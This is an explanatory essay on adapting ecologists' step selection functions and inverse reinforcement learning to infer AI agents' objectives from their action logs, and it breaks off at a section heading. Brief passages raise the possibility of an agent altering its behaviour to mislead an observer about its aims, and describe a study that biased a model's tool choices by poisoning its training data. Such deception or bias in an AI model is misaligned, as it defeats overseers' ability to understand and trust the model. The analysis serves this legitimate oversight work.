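# Inferring an AI agent's objectives from its actions with step selection functions

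## From animal tracks to agent logs: the shared problem

A step selection function (SSF) is a statistical model that ecologists use to infer from an animal's recorded movements what attracts it to some places and keeps it away from others. The method compares each move the animal made with moves it could have made from the same spot. This comparison requires only a series of choices and some measured features by which the options differed, so the chooser need not be an animal. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code or searching the web. Its log also records a series of choices, so in principle the same method can estimate what attracts and repels the agent.

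Ecologists study animal movement using telemetry, the remote tracking of animals with collars or tags. A GPS collar records the animal's position at fixed intervals, and the straight line between two successive positions is called a step. In *Wolves Influence Elk Movements*, Fortin, Beyer and colleagues (2005) tracked 13 female elk in Yellowstone National Park, recording one position every five hours and yielding 7,600 steps. They matched each step with 200 random ones that started at the same point but differed in length or direction. They then compared the elk's steps with the random ones on features such as the distance to the nearest road, the presence of a steep slope, how heavily wolves used the area, and whether the step ended in aspen, conifer forest or open ground.

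A step in this sense is partly an artefact of the collar, which samples the elk's continuous path every five hours. The elk doesn't choose its next position on that schedule. An agent's log has an advantage here because it records actual decisions. Each entry can hold the information the program had, the actions open to it, and the one it took. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) collected records of this form in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools.) They gave five language models a request, such as sending an email, and a list of two, three or five tools that could all do the job, then noted which tool the model called. The model saw each tool's server name, tool name, description and list of accepted inputs, but not how the tool worked inside. Everything it saw about the tools is in the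 record.

So the analyst has to sample alternatives for the elk, but when a language model chooses from a menu, the log already contains the options. A coding agent that writes a command from scratch chooses among a practically endless number of texts, so the analyst has to sample alternatives there too. Some agents' logs are literally movement tracks. The simulation in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) places language model agents on a plane. At each time step, the prompt gives an agent its position, its score, its recent interactions and its neighbours' positions, and the model returns a direction and distance to move, plus a sentence or so of reasoning.

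Preference has to be inferred from these records, because behavior also depends on what was available. An elk that spends most of its time on open ground may live where most of the ground is open. *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat-selection modeling* (Northrup, Vander Wal and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines preference as the selection an animal would show if all habitat types were equally available. In the Yellowstone study, aspen covered less than one percent of the landscape, so an elk that ended five percent of its steps in aspen would be seeking it out, even though it spent nearly all its time elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that calls a search tool nine times in ten may not prefer that tool if the log shows that usually no other was available.

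In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) describes the same problem for a radar that adapts its signals to whatever it is tracking. An outside observer sees the radar's inputs and responses, and wants to know first whether the responses are consistent with maximizing anything, and then what that might be, in order to predict the next response. The order of those questions matters for AI agents too, because a fitted model will return coefficients whether or not the agent has anything worth calling an objective. Krishnamurthy also considers how to design a radar that hides its aims from such an observer. Ecologists have little reason to worry that an elk is changing its behavior to influence what an observer infers, but this is a greater concern with an AI agent.

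### The vocabulary of choice

*Utility* is a number that represents how strongly a chooser favours an option. If a language model tends to call tool A rather than tool B, an analyst might give A a utility of 0.69 and B a utility of 0. The number summarizes choices and need not match any feeling or any quantity stored inside the chooser. The models used here depend only on differences between utilities, so 10.69 and 10 would describe the same behaviour.

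The *softmax* turns utilities into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each utility and divides by the total over all the options:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

In an example from Rodríguez, the utilities are log 2 (about 0.69) and 0. Their exponentials are 2 and 1, so the first option is chosen two times in three. A *temperature* τ, which divides each utility in the formula, controls how sharply choices follow utilities. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the 2:1 split to 4:1, and a very high temperature brings the split close to even. When the analyst builds the utility from measured features of the options, the model is a *conditional logit*. If A and B differ only in that A's description explains its inputs, the gap of 0.69 is the *selection coefficient* β for that feature, which is the change in the log of relative choice probability when the feature rises by one unit.

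The *likelihood* is the probability that a model assigns to the choices that occurred. If the log shows A, A, B, a model with a 2:1 split between A and B gives this sequence a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.148, and a model with an even split gives it 0.125. The 2:1 split has the highest likelihood of any split for this log. Fitting means searching for the coefficients with the highest likelihood.

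Describing a sequence of choices requires a few more terms. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026), a study of migrating white storks, explains them with a map divided into 25 cells. The *state* is the chooser's situation, which on this map is the cell it is in. An *action* is something the chooser can do in that state, which here means moving in one of eight compass directions or staying. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance 0.9 for moving south from a certain northern cell and 0.1 for staying there.

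*Reward* is the immediate payoff of a state or action, and *value* also includes the payoffs that follow. Zhu and colleagues use the example of a taxi driver who must weigh a fare against where the trip will leave the car. In a made-up case, one trip pays 30 and ends in a quiet suburb where later work is worth 10, while another pays 20 and ends at an airport where later work is worth 40. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, which slightly reduces later payoffs, the *action value* Q is 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 39 for the first trip and 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 56 for the second. An analyst who fitted a model to single trips without their consequences could easily conclude, wrongly, that a driver who takes the airport trip likes low fares.

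"Reward" can mean two things that are easily confused. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, the reward is a numerical signal that the program receives from its environment (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, 2021). The reward that an analyst infers from a log is a function that would account for the trained agent's behaviour. This function may match the training signal, but training does not guarantee that it will.

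### What corresponds to what

The *movement kernel* is the distribution of steps an animal would take if it had no preference among places. An SSF multiplies this kernel by a term for the habitat's attraction. The counterpart for an agent is the *reference policy*, the distribution of actions it would produce without the objective of interest. For a language model, this might be the actions it tends to take when the prompt leaves that objective out.

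| Animal track | Agent log | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | State | Loose. A location is a point on a map; an agent's state includes everything it has read so far, and perhaps reasoning that the log omits. |
| Step | Action | Exact as an item chosen from a set; loose where the result of the action is uncertain. |
| Habitat covariates | Option features | Exact. Both are measured numbers that β multiplies. |
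| Movement kernel | Reference policy | Exact in the formula, loose in meaning: one describes locomotion, the other habits acquired in training. |
| Behavioural mode | Internal state | Loose. Resting and foraging have biological backing; an agent's internal conditions may not fall into a few kinds. |

The kernel row has a precedent from outside the SSF literature. Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, modelled groups of ten guppies in a tank with a sheltered corner. Their model starts from "passive dynamics", the way a fish would change heading if it had no preference among headings, and multiplies them by the exponential of minus the discounted future cost of each possible new heading. The passive dynamics act as the kernel, and the exponential acts as a selection term that takes future costs into account. They estimated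 that the guppies put more weight on swimming in line with the group than on heading for the shelter. They noted that their method recovers only relative costs, much as ecologists' models of habitat selection recover only relative probabilities.

The last row of the table deserves the most suspicion. In *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations*, Florko, Togunov and colleagues (2024) analysed the track of a single ringed seal and found that its association with prey diversity varied with its behaviour, and was positive during one slow-moving behaviour. One set of coefficients for the whole track would have blended these behaviours. Ecologists can at least check an inferred behavioural mode against what they know of seals, but there is no comparable body of knowledge about language model agents.

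*Understanding step selection analysis through numerical integration* (2023) describes three ways ecologists have used the term "step selection function": for the habitat term alone, for the product of that term and the movement kernel, and for the full probability after normalization. The product is the most useful sense for a comparison with agents, because it keeps habit and preference as separate factors.

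### Three traditions

Economists worked on this problem first. Around 1970, transport planners forecast travel with "gravity models", which divided a city into zones and predicted the flow between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. The economist Daniel McFadden proposed modelling individual travellers and the options each one faced. He set out the statistics in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a November 1972 working paper published in 1974. His team tested the approach on BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. McFadden later recalled in Access Magazine that the team forecast BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent.

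McFadden adds that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons. The team had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how much they would use the bus. Similarly, a model used to infer preferences from a log can predict choices very well even though some of its coefficients misstate what the chooser cares about.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) came out of computer science. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. One use they had in mind was to discover the reward "being optimized by a natural system", and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) cite their introduction for examples such as foraging bees. Ng and Russell also identified a lasting difficulty, which is that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour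 optimal. Later work dropped the assumption that behaviour is optimal. In the maximum-entropy version that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, the agent can take worse actions, but with lower probability. A softmax sets these probabilities, which returned IRL to a form econometricians already knew.

In *Analyzing animal movement using deep learning*, Fronville, Pichler and colleagues (2026) credit the step selection function to two 2005 papers, one by Rhodes and colleagues and the other an elk study by Fortin and colleagues. An older method, the resource selection function, compared the places an animal used with places drawn from its whole home range. The step selection function compared each step only with places the animal could have reached at that moment. The elk study shows why this change was worth making, because the elk had no single ranking of habitats that held across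 the park. Where wolves were scarce, elk favoured steps that ended in aspen. As the risk of meeting wolves rose, that preference faded, and in the areas wolves used most, the elk selected conifer forest most strongly.

The traditions have since borrowed from one another. *A Multi-State Conditional Logistic Regression Model for the Analysis of Animal Movement* (2016) describes an SSF as a model of the discrete choices an animal makes at each time step. In *Learning from lions*, Cobb, Markham and Roberts (2017) took up the aim of IRL and inferred a map of attracting and repelling places that changes over time from the GPS tracks of lions in Zimbabwe. Zhu and colleagues fitted rewards and temperatures together to 140 yearly tracks from 79 storks, and their preferred model sorted the tracks into four kinds of reward and three levels of temperature. If a model leaves out temperature, a bird that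 pursues the same goal less steadily can appear to have a different goal.

Most of this exchange has applied ideas about artificial agents to animals. No published study appears to have fitted a step selection function, under that name, to the actions of an AI agent, though some work comes close. *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned* (2023) trains artificial foragers by reinforcement learning and describes them by the probability of a step of each length, which is the sort of thing a movement kernel contains. Li and colleagues fit a conditional logit, the selection half of the method, to language models' tool choices, with extra terms for a tool's position in the list. Using the whole method on agents requires combining these separate literatures. The algebra applies unchanged, but ecologists' working knowledge, such as how many random steps are enough, comes from animals, and nobody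 seems to have tested it on software.

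## How a step selection function is fitted

An SSF gives a probability to every place an animal could reach by the time of its next recorded position. Let s be the animal's current location, s′ a place it might go next, and x(s′) the measured features of that place, such as its forest cover and its distance from a road. The probability of moving to s′ is

p(s′ | s) = w(s′) φ(s′ | s) / ∫ w(z) φ(z | s) dz

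Here φ is the movement kernel, z runs over all the places within reach, and w is the habitat selection function:

w(s′) = exp(β · x(s′))

With several features, β · x is the sum of each feature times its own selection coefficient.

Suppose a deer stands near a patch of open ground, and an equally large patch of forest lies farther away. Based on the kernel alone, the deer is twice as likely to move to the open patch. If w is 1 for open ground and 3 for forest, multiplying the kernel by w gives a ratio of 2 to 3, so the deer is more likely to move to the forest. If the deer went to the two patches equally often, w for forest would be 2. It would still be selecting forest, because its ordinary movement favours the nearer patch.

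The integral in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. *Understanding step selection analysis through numerical integration*, a review by Théo Michelot and colleagues, explains that the formula compares the suitability of one step with that of all other possible steps, where suitability covers both the habitat and how easily the animal can get there. The likelihood of a whole track is the product of these probabilities over its steps. This assumes that the recorded positions are accurate and evenly spaced in time, and that each step is independent of the others given where the animal has been so far.

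The integral also makes fitting difficult. It depends on w, which depends on a map, and no simple formula describes where the forests and roads of a real landscape lie. The integral therefore cannot be solved exactly, and a computer has to approximate it for every step in the track each time it tries a new value of β.

### Replacing the integral with sampled points

The usual approximation is Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an integral by averaging over random points. If the analyst draws the points from the kernel φ, the average of w at those points approximates the integral of w times φ. The average does not need to include φ because places where φ is larger are already sampled more often.

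1. Draw K control points from φ, and add the place where the animal actually went as point 0.
2. Replace the integral with the average of w over these K + 1 points.
3. Drop φ(s′ | s) from the numerator and 1/(K + 1) from the denominator. Neither depends on β, so neither affects which β has the highest likelihood.

What remains is

exp(β · x₀) / [exp(β · x₀) + exp(β · x₁) + … + exp(β · x_K)]

This is the conditional logit, with the sampled points as the choice set. Strictly, Monte Carlo integration would leave out the observed point. Michelot and colleagues include it because doing so reduces bias when there are few control points and makes no difference when there are many.

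Hooten, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Movement Models with Mechanistic Selection Functions*, derive the same expression from ordinary logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. They label the observed point 1 and each control point 0, and give every step its own intercept to allow for changes in what is available. They then condition on each step having exactly one point labelled 1, which cancels the intercepts.

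Any constant inside w cancels in the same way. Hooten and colleagues note that an analyst can therefore infer that an animal selects one resource more than another, but not the absolute probability that it selects either.

Sampling control points also biases the estimates of β. The Monte Carlo average is unbiased, but fitting uses its logarithm, which tends to be too low when the average is noisy. The bias shrinks as the number of control points grows. Econometricians call this procedure simulated maximum likelihood. If the action log records every option the AI agent had at each choice, the analyst can avoid this bias by summing over those options instead of a sample.

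### A worked example

Suppose every choice set has one point in forest and two in open ground, and the animal takes the forest point in 60 of 100 steps. Let x be 1 for forest and 0 for open ground. Each open point has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the probability of taking the forest point is

exp(β) / (exp(β) + 2)

The likelihood is highest when this probability equals the observed share, 0.6. Solving gives exp(β) = 3, so β = ln 3, or about 1.10. An animal with no preference would have β = 0 and would take the forest point one time in three. In real data the mix of habitats changes from step to step, so a computer searches for the β that maximizes the likelihood.

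The estimate from a hundred steps is still fairly uncertain. The standard error of β here is 1/√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), about 0.20, so the 95 percent interval for exp(β) is roughly 2 to 4.5.

The answer for two habitats can be checked by hand with the formula that *How Can Overlooking Social Interactions, Space Familiarity or Other “Invisible Landscapes”* (2025) gives for the older resource selection function. The formula divides each habitat's share of use by its share of what was available, then takes the log of the ratio between the two results. Forest has 0.6 / (1/3) = 1.8 and open ground has 0.4 / (2/3) = 0.6, so the ratio is again 3.

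In *Relative Selection Strength*, Avgar, Lele and colleagues (2017) give that name to the ratio of w at one location to w at another, which is 3 in the example. If a forest point and an open point are equally easy to reach and alike in every other feature in the model, the animal is three times as likely to choose the forest point. How often it ends up in forest also depends on which points are available. With the same β, an animal choosing among one forest point and nineteen open ones would choose the forest point only 3 times in 22, about 14 percent.

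The ratio can also make a trivial difference look important. Avgar, Lele and colleagues imagine four locations with selection probabilities of 0.18, 0.90, 0.001 and 0.005. The second is five times as likely to be selected as the first, and the fourth is five times as likely as the third, but the difference between the first two matters far more ecologically. A fit that recovers only ratios can't distinguish the two pairs.

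A coefficient also depends on what else is in the model. The same paper fits a resource selection function to 5,686 autumn locations of elk in Colorado, using distance from off-highway roads and an index of habitat suitability. In the exponential model, the form used throughout this section, each extra kilometre from a road multiplies relative selection by about 1.53 where the index is 0, but by only 1.02 where it is 1. In a logistic model of the same data, roads matter more in good habitat. The logistic model also fits much better: its AIC, a measure of misfit plus 2 for every parameter, is 416 points lower. The exponential form is convenient, but it is an assumption about behaviour.

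None of these numbers measures how much an animal needs a feature or benefits from it. An animal that must drink to survive may visit water for only ten minutes a day, so few of its steps end there and the coefficient for water may be small. The deer might choose forest for shade or to avoid people, and it might gain more weight in the open. A researcher would need data on survival, condition or offspring to find out whether forest is good for the deer. Similarly, a coefficient from an agent's log measures how strongly a feature shifts the agent's choices, not whether those choices helped with the task.

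### Estimating movement and selection together

So far the derivation has treated φ as known. The early method estimated it from the step lengths and turning angles in the track, which habitat had already affected. Animals tend to linger in places they favour, so the recorded steps are usually shorter than those they would take across uniform ground. Control points drawn from these steps are therefore too close to the start, which biases the estimate of β. The method also treats the estimated kernel as certain.

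Importance sampling removes the need to know φ in advance. The analyst draws control points from any convenient distribution h that covers everywhere the animal could go, and corrects for that choice by dividing by h:

w(s′) φ(s′ | s) / Σₖ [w(zₖ) φ(zₖ | s) / h(zₖ | s)]

If h puts twice as many points in one area as in another, each point in the first area counts half as much. Because φ is now part of the likelihood, the analyst can estimate its parameters along with β. If φ is known and the analyst sets h equal to it, the two cancel in the sum, which gives the earlier formula.

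The choice of h affects the precision of the approximation and involves no assumption about the animal. The approximation is most precise when h has the same shape as w times φ, because the points then fall where the animal is likely to go. A distribution fitted to the observed steps is a reasonable choice.

Avgar, Potts and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated step selection analysis*, found a way to do the joint estimation with standard software. They assume that, without habitat selection, step lengths follow one of a few standard distributions. One is the gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers with a shape and a scale parameter. The log of its density at step length l is

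constant − l/scale + (shape − 1) × ln l

This is a sum of known quantities, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient, which is the form a conditional logit requires. The analyst can therefore add l and ln l to the features, as if they were properties of the habitat. Adding the cosine of the turning angle likewise accounts for the animal's tendency to keep going in one direction.

The fitted coefficients on l and ln l correct the distribution that supplied the control points. Suppose that distribution had a shape of 2 and a scale of 250 metres, which gives a mean step of 500 metres. If the fit returns 0.001 per metre for l and 0 for ln l, the corrected scale is 1/(1/250 − 0.001), or about 333 metres. The mean step without habitat selection is then about 667 metres, so habitat selection had been shortening the animal's steps.

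The integrated method also allows one variable to enter both the kernel and w. For example, deep snow may slow an animal down, which belongs in the kernel, and the animal may avoid snowy places, which belongs in w. With suitable interaction terms, an analyst can test whether the animal travels faster by day or keeps a straighter course in some terrain.

Avgar and colleagues tested the method on simulated animals that moved between neighbouring cells, using only every hundredth position. The true selection coefficient was 1, but the estimates were appreciably higher. They hesitate to call this bias, because the coefficient for one small move is a different quantity from the coefficient for the net result of a hundred. In separate simulations, they found that using more than about 400 positions added little precision, although some estimates of movement parameters were still very inaccurate.

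Coefficients can be misleading if read too literally. In one result, the model left out step length but included habitat quality both at the end of the step and along the way, and the coefficient for quality along the way was negative in finely mixed landscapes. The animals were attracted to good habitat and seldom crossed it without stopping there, so the negative coefficient did not mean they were avoiding it.

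The coefficients also depend on the time between positions and on how much similar habitat clumps together. Signer, Scherer and colleagues (2025) varied both in simulations in *The 4th Dimension in Animal Movement*. Clumping had a much stronger effect on the coefficients, while short intervals made the estimates more variable. This makes sense because a short step in a clumped landscape usually ends in the same habitat as its control points, and a choice between identical options doesn't show a preference. Comparing coefficients between studies is therefore risky. An analyst of an agent's log would face a similar problem when deciding whether to count a single command or a finished subtask as a step.

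### How many control points, and which kernel

Michelot and colleagues simulated a track of 1,000 positions with β = 5 to see how the choice of points affects the estimate. The simulated steps had a mean length of 0.5, and the animal tended to keep its heading. They then estimated β with between 5 and 200 points per step, placed in three ways:

- at random, evenly over a disc whose radius was the longest observed step
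- by importance sampling, using distributions fitted to the observed step lengths and turning angles
- on a regular grid over the disc, a method called quadrature

They repeated each random scheme 50 times at every number of points. The grid involves no chance, so it needed only one run. They measured error against the estimate that 5,000 points would give rather than the true value of 5, because they wanted to isolate the integration error, and even a perfect integral would not return exactly 5 from a track of limited length.

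More points reduced the error under all three schemes. Importance sampling gave less variable estimates than uniform random sampling. The grid generally overestimated β, and both random schemes seemed to do better. The authors describe the exercise as an illustration and do not recommend one scheme for every study. They advise adding points until the estimates stop changing. Published studies have used from 2 to 200 points per step, and the Yellowstone elk study used 200.

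The second test used real positions of a red deer in northern Germany, taken six hours apart, with forest cover as the only habitat feature. It kept the same control points and changed only the kernel.

| Step length | Turning angle | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | wrapped Cauchy | 2500 |
| gamma | uniform | 2507 |
| gamma | von Mises | 2509 |
| exponential | uniform | 2521 |

The von Mises distribution is a bell curve wrapped around a circle, while a uniform distribution makes all turns equally likely. With gamma steps, switching from uniform to von Mises turns raises AIC by 2, which is exactly the penalty for one extra parameter, so the fit essentially did not improve. The best model combines two distributions that conditional logit software cannot handle, because their logs cannot be written as a sum of known quantities times coefficients. AIC only ranks the candidates, so even the best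 model could describe the deer poorly.

Michelot and colleagues use this result to argue that the model is the equation with w, φ and the integral. Conditional logistic regression, another name for fitting a conditional logit, is one tool for fitting that model, and it works when w and φ both have exponential form. Ecologists often present step selection analysis as the regression itself, with the observed step as a "case" and the random steps as "controls". Confusing the model with the regression has led them to try a narrower range of kernels and to treat control points as places the animal considered. That interpretation has some basis when the points come from a known φ. Under importance sampling, the points are only a means of approximating the integral, and with enough of them their distribution makes no difference. However, adding points won't correct a wrong assumption about what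 the animal could reach.

### Checking predictions on held-out steps

A fitted SSF should predict steps that were not used to fit it. *Uniting Statistical and Individual-Based Approaches for Animal Movement Modelling* (2014) illustrates a common check. The researchers fitted their model to a random 80 percent of the choice sets. In each remaining set, they used the model to score the observed step and 20 random ones, and ranked the observed step from 1 (lowest score) to 21 (highest). They counted how often the observed step had each rank and computed the correlation between rank and frequency. The correlation averaged 0.94 over 100 repetitions, against −0.02 by chance.

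That result is good but weaker than it looks, because the correlation uses only the order of the frequencies. If the observed step landed in the lowest rank 4 percent of the time and in the highest 5.5 percent, with a steady rise between, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the model could barely pick out the real step. Random splitting also puts steps from the same animals in both the fitting and held-out sets, often within a few hours of each other.

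*MoveBench* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, with 2.6 million GPS positions from more than 800 animals of 110 species. One part covers later movements of animals the model has seen, and the other covers movements of animals it has not. Each forecast is a probability distribution over places. Its score is the average distance from the forecast to the animal's true position, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. The second term keeps the score from unduly penalizing a forecast that is spread out because the animal's position is uncertain. When forecasts on this benchmark were scored on distance alone, the best one was that the animal would stay where it was.

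The most useful baseline is a correlated random walk, which draws its steps from fitted distributions of length and turning angle and ignores habitat. It is in effect a movement kernel without a selection function, so if a model cannot beat it, adding habitat data has not improved the model's predictions. Most models usually beat this baseline on later movements of the animals they were fitted to, but most did not do so consistently on new animals. Kay and colleagues conclude that the models had learned responses to the environment that were specific to individuals. A coefficient can therefore describe one animal well and another poorly, and there is no obvious reason to expect coefficients to transfer better between AI agents.

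### Neural step selection models

An ordinary SSF can represent only the effects that the analyst writes into it. If an animal prefers moderate cover to both bare and dense ground, a single linear coefficient for cover will miss this. Fronville and colleagues replace the product of w and φ with the exponential of a neural network's output and leave the rest of the likelihood unchanged. The network can learn curves and interactions that the analyst did not specify.

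In tests on simulated tracks with one straight-line effect, the network recovered the effect about as well as the ordinary model did. With nine features and three true interactions among 36 possible pairs, both methods found the three. The network underestimated them, with a mean squared error of 0.27 against 0.15 for the ordinary model, but it was better at keeping the absent interactions near zero, where its error was 0.08 against 0.18. Averaged over all effects, the network had the smaller error. Someone who wants to know how strong a particular interaction is might still prefer the ordinary model.

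The network has no β, so Fronville and colleagues estimate effects after fitting, by changing an input and recording the average change in the output. They get uncertainties by refitting the network to resampled data. Merging w and φ helps with prediction. In the tracks of eight wild boar around Berlin, for instance, the network captured that turning depended on how built-up the ground was. But the merged function no longer separates how the animal moves from where it prefers to be, and that separation is much of the reason for applying an SSF to an agent.

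*MoveFormer* (Cífka, Chamaillé-Jammes and Liutkus, 2023) replaces β in the softmax over candidate locations with a new vector of weights at each step. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, computes these weights from the animal's earlier movements, so they can depend on where the animal has been. Ordinary SSFs capture this dependence only crudely, for example with a feature that marks places the animal has visited before.

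Cífka and colleagues trained and tested their model on about a million positions, two a day, mostly from birds and mammals. Given 16 candidate locations, it ranked the true next one first 22 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent when they blocked the same model's access to earlier positions and 6 percent for guessing. Predictions tended to be best with 5 to 25 days of history. This is decent evidence that past movement helps prediction, but they compared the model only with reduced versions of itself, not with a conventional step selection function.

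Because the weights change at every step, no single number describes the animal's preference for forest. To find out which features the model relies on, the authors shuffled one feature at a time among the candidates and measured how far accuracy fell. The candidate's distance, direction and land cover mattered most. A drop in accuracy shows that a feature matters to the prediction, but not whether it attracts or repels the animal, which the sign of β would show. The method also needs a lot of data, and the authors doubt that many single-species datasets are large enough to train it.

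The gain in prediction is uneven as well. In the tests by Kay and colleagues, none of the neural models consistently beat an integrated SSF with ordinary linear coefficients. The deepSSF model, which takes in the whole surrounding map as an image, predicted best for animals in its training data and worst for new ones. MoveFormer had the best average over both groups of animals. On average, the models did best with 64 numbers per location that another neural network had learned, ahead of 96 named variables such as temperature and vegetation. An integrated SSF fitted to those 64 numbers still gives a β for each, but it is hard to say what an animal that selects for one of them is looking for.

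## Separating what an agent wants from what it can easily do

A selection coefficient measures how far an animal's choices depart from what it would have done with no preference, so the estimate depends on what the analyst assumes was available. Suppose an animal ends 80 percent of its steps in forest. If half the ground within reach is forest, an indifferent animal would split its steps evenly. This one has odds of 4 to 1, so β = ln 4, or about 1.39. If 80 percent of the ground within reach is forest, an indifferent animal would leave the same record, and β = 0. Other assumptions about what was within reach give other estimates from the same record:

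| Forest within reach | Odds of forest with no preference | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | −1.56 |

The animal behaves identically in every row. More data would not help an analyst who picked the wrong row, because recording more steps only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate.

In *Relative Selection Strength*, Avgar and colleagues call identifying the available units a major and unresolved problem. Signer and colleagues point out that drawing available points from the whole home range, as the older resource selection function does, assumes that the animal could cross that range between two recorded positions.

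Some places are also hard to avoid. A seabird that returns to its nest every evening has to cross the water around the colony, and an analyst who ignores this trip may conclude that the bird likes that water. Similarly, a coding agent that must open a file before editing it will open many files, whether or not it wants to open files for their own sake.

### Why movement and selection have to be fitted together

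The movement kernel is supposed to account for these constraints, but estimating it from the recorded steps alone, as the early method did, gives wrong estimates of both the kernel and β.

A small example shows the size of the error. At every step, an animal can reach one near patch and one far patch, and exactly one of them is forest. The animal does not favour near patches, but it is three times as likely to choose forest as open ground, so it chooses forest in 75 percent of its steps. The near patch is forest in 80 percent of steps. The animal therefore takes the near patch in 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65 percent of its steps.

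An analyst who estimates the kernel first will conclude that the animal favours near patches by 65 to 35. Fitting β with that kernel held fixed then gives a preference for forest of 2.2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, because the kernel already accounts for some of the forest choices. Fitting both together recovers the even kernel and the 3 to 1 preference. This is possible because forest was the far patch in 20 of the steps. If forest had been the near patch every time, no method could have distinguished a preference for forest from a tendency to take short steps.

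Forester, Im and Rathouz demonstrated the problem in 2009 and showed that adding distance to the model substantially reduces the bias in selection estimates. In their simulations of integrated step selection analysis, Avgar and colleagues found the same effect on selection, but it was fairly weak and faded as similar habitat became more clumped. Accounting for habitat also changed the kernel, making the estimated mean step clearly longer than the observed one but still slightly shorter than the true mean without selection. Avgar and colleagues conclude that movement and selection may not be completely separable when positions are recorded less often than the animal makes decisions. A log of an agent's individual actions would mostly avoid this weakness.

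### The reference policy as a movement kernel

The closest parallel in AI comes from a common way of training language models. Developers start from an existing model and train it to earn reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The starting model supplies the reference policy, π_ref. For one decision with actions a and rewards r(a), training looks for the policy π that maximises

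J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − τ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they differ more. The temperature τ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

The best policy turns out to be

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/τ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) takes only a few lines. Taking logs of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

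r(a) = τ log[π*(a) / π_ref(a)] + τ log Z

Putting this expression for r(a) into J(π) cancels the reference policy and leaves

J(π) = τ log Z − τ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π*(a)]

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, provided the reference policy gives every action some probability.

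This has the same form as the step selection function, with the reference policy in place of φ, exp(r/τ) in place of w, and Z in place of the integral. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each β is the feature's weight divided by τ. A feature worth 1 point of reward at τ = 0.2 gives β = 5, and so does a feature worth 2 points at τ = 0.4, so the analyst can recover the ratio but not the reward's scale. The analyst also can't recover the term τ log Z, which is the same for every action on a menu and cancels like any constant in w.

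The exponent can safely use the reward r alone only when an action has no later consequences. Otherwise, the action value Q replaces r. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives this form, and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the matching result for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

Real training may not reach this optimum. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that developers don't always include an explicit penalty, but still consider the formula a reasonable model because training starts at the base model and usually stops well before it converges. This supports treating the result as an approximation, but it doesn't give the analyst a value for τ.

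The paper's main subject is self-distillation, a training method for which the formula gives the wrong answer. A copy of the model is given a correct solution and then grades the model's own attempts. The optimal policy is still the base policy multiplied by an exponential, but the exponent measures how much likelier an attempt becomes once the copy has been given a correct solution. Attempts that resemble typical solutions gain the most. In a toy test with 100 actions, two separate blocks of 25 earned the same reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty kept both blocks in use, while self-distillation collapsed onto whichever block the base policy slightly favoured, however strong the penalty. An analyst who divided the self-distilled policy by the base policy would wrongly infer that one block had earned more reward, although the same division would have been roughly right after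 ordinary training.

### A tool chosen 80 percent of the time

Suppose an agent has two search tools and calls tool A 80 percent of the time. If its reference policy also called A 80 percent of the time, then π/π_ref is 1 for both tools, and the log contains no evidence of a trained preference between them. If the reference policy called each tool equally often, the reward for A is higher than the reward for B by τ ln 4. If the reference policy called A 95 percent of the time, training moved the agent away from A, even though the agent still calls A more often than B. These three cases correspond to the rows of the forest table.

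Nicolicioiu and colleagues state that under ordinary reinforcement learning, two outputs with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model. If training rewards correct answers equally whichever of two tools the agent uses, it will therefore preserve any imbalance in how often the base model used each tool.

Whether a lopsided habit counts as something the agent wants is partly a matter of definition. An elk's stride isn't a preference for the places it lands, but a language model's habits come from text and can include leanings toward one company's product. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) continued the pre-training of one model on about 3.5 million tokens saturated with the description of a single tool, which strengthened the model's preference for that tool's provider. No reward was involved, so an analyst who took the retrained model as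 the reference would find no preference. An analyst who needs to predict the agent's next call should use the product of φ and w. Dividing out the reference policy makes sense when the goal is to learn what a particular stage of training, or a particular instruction, added.

### When the base model is unavailable

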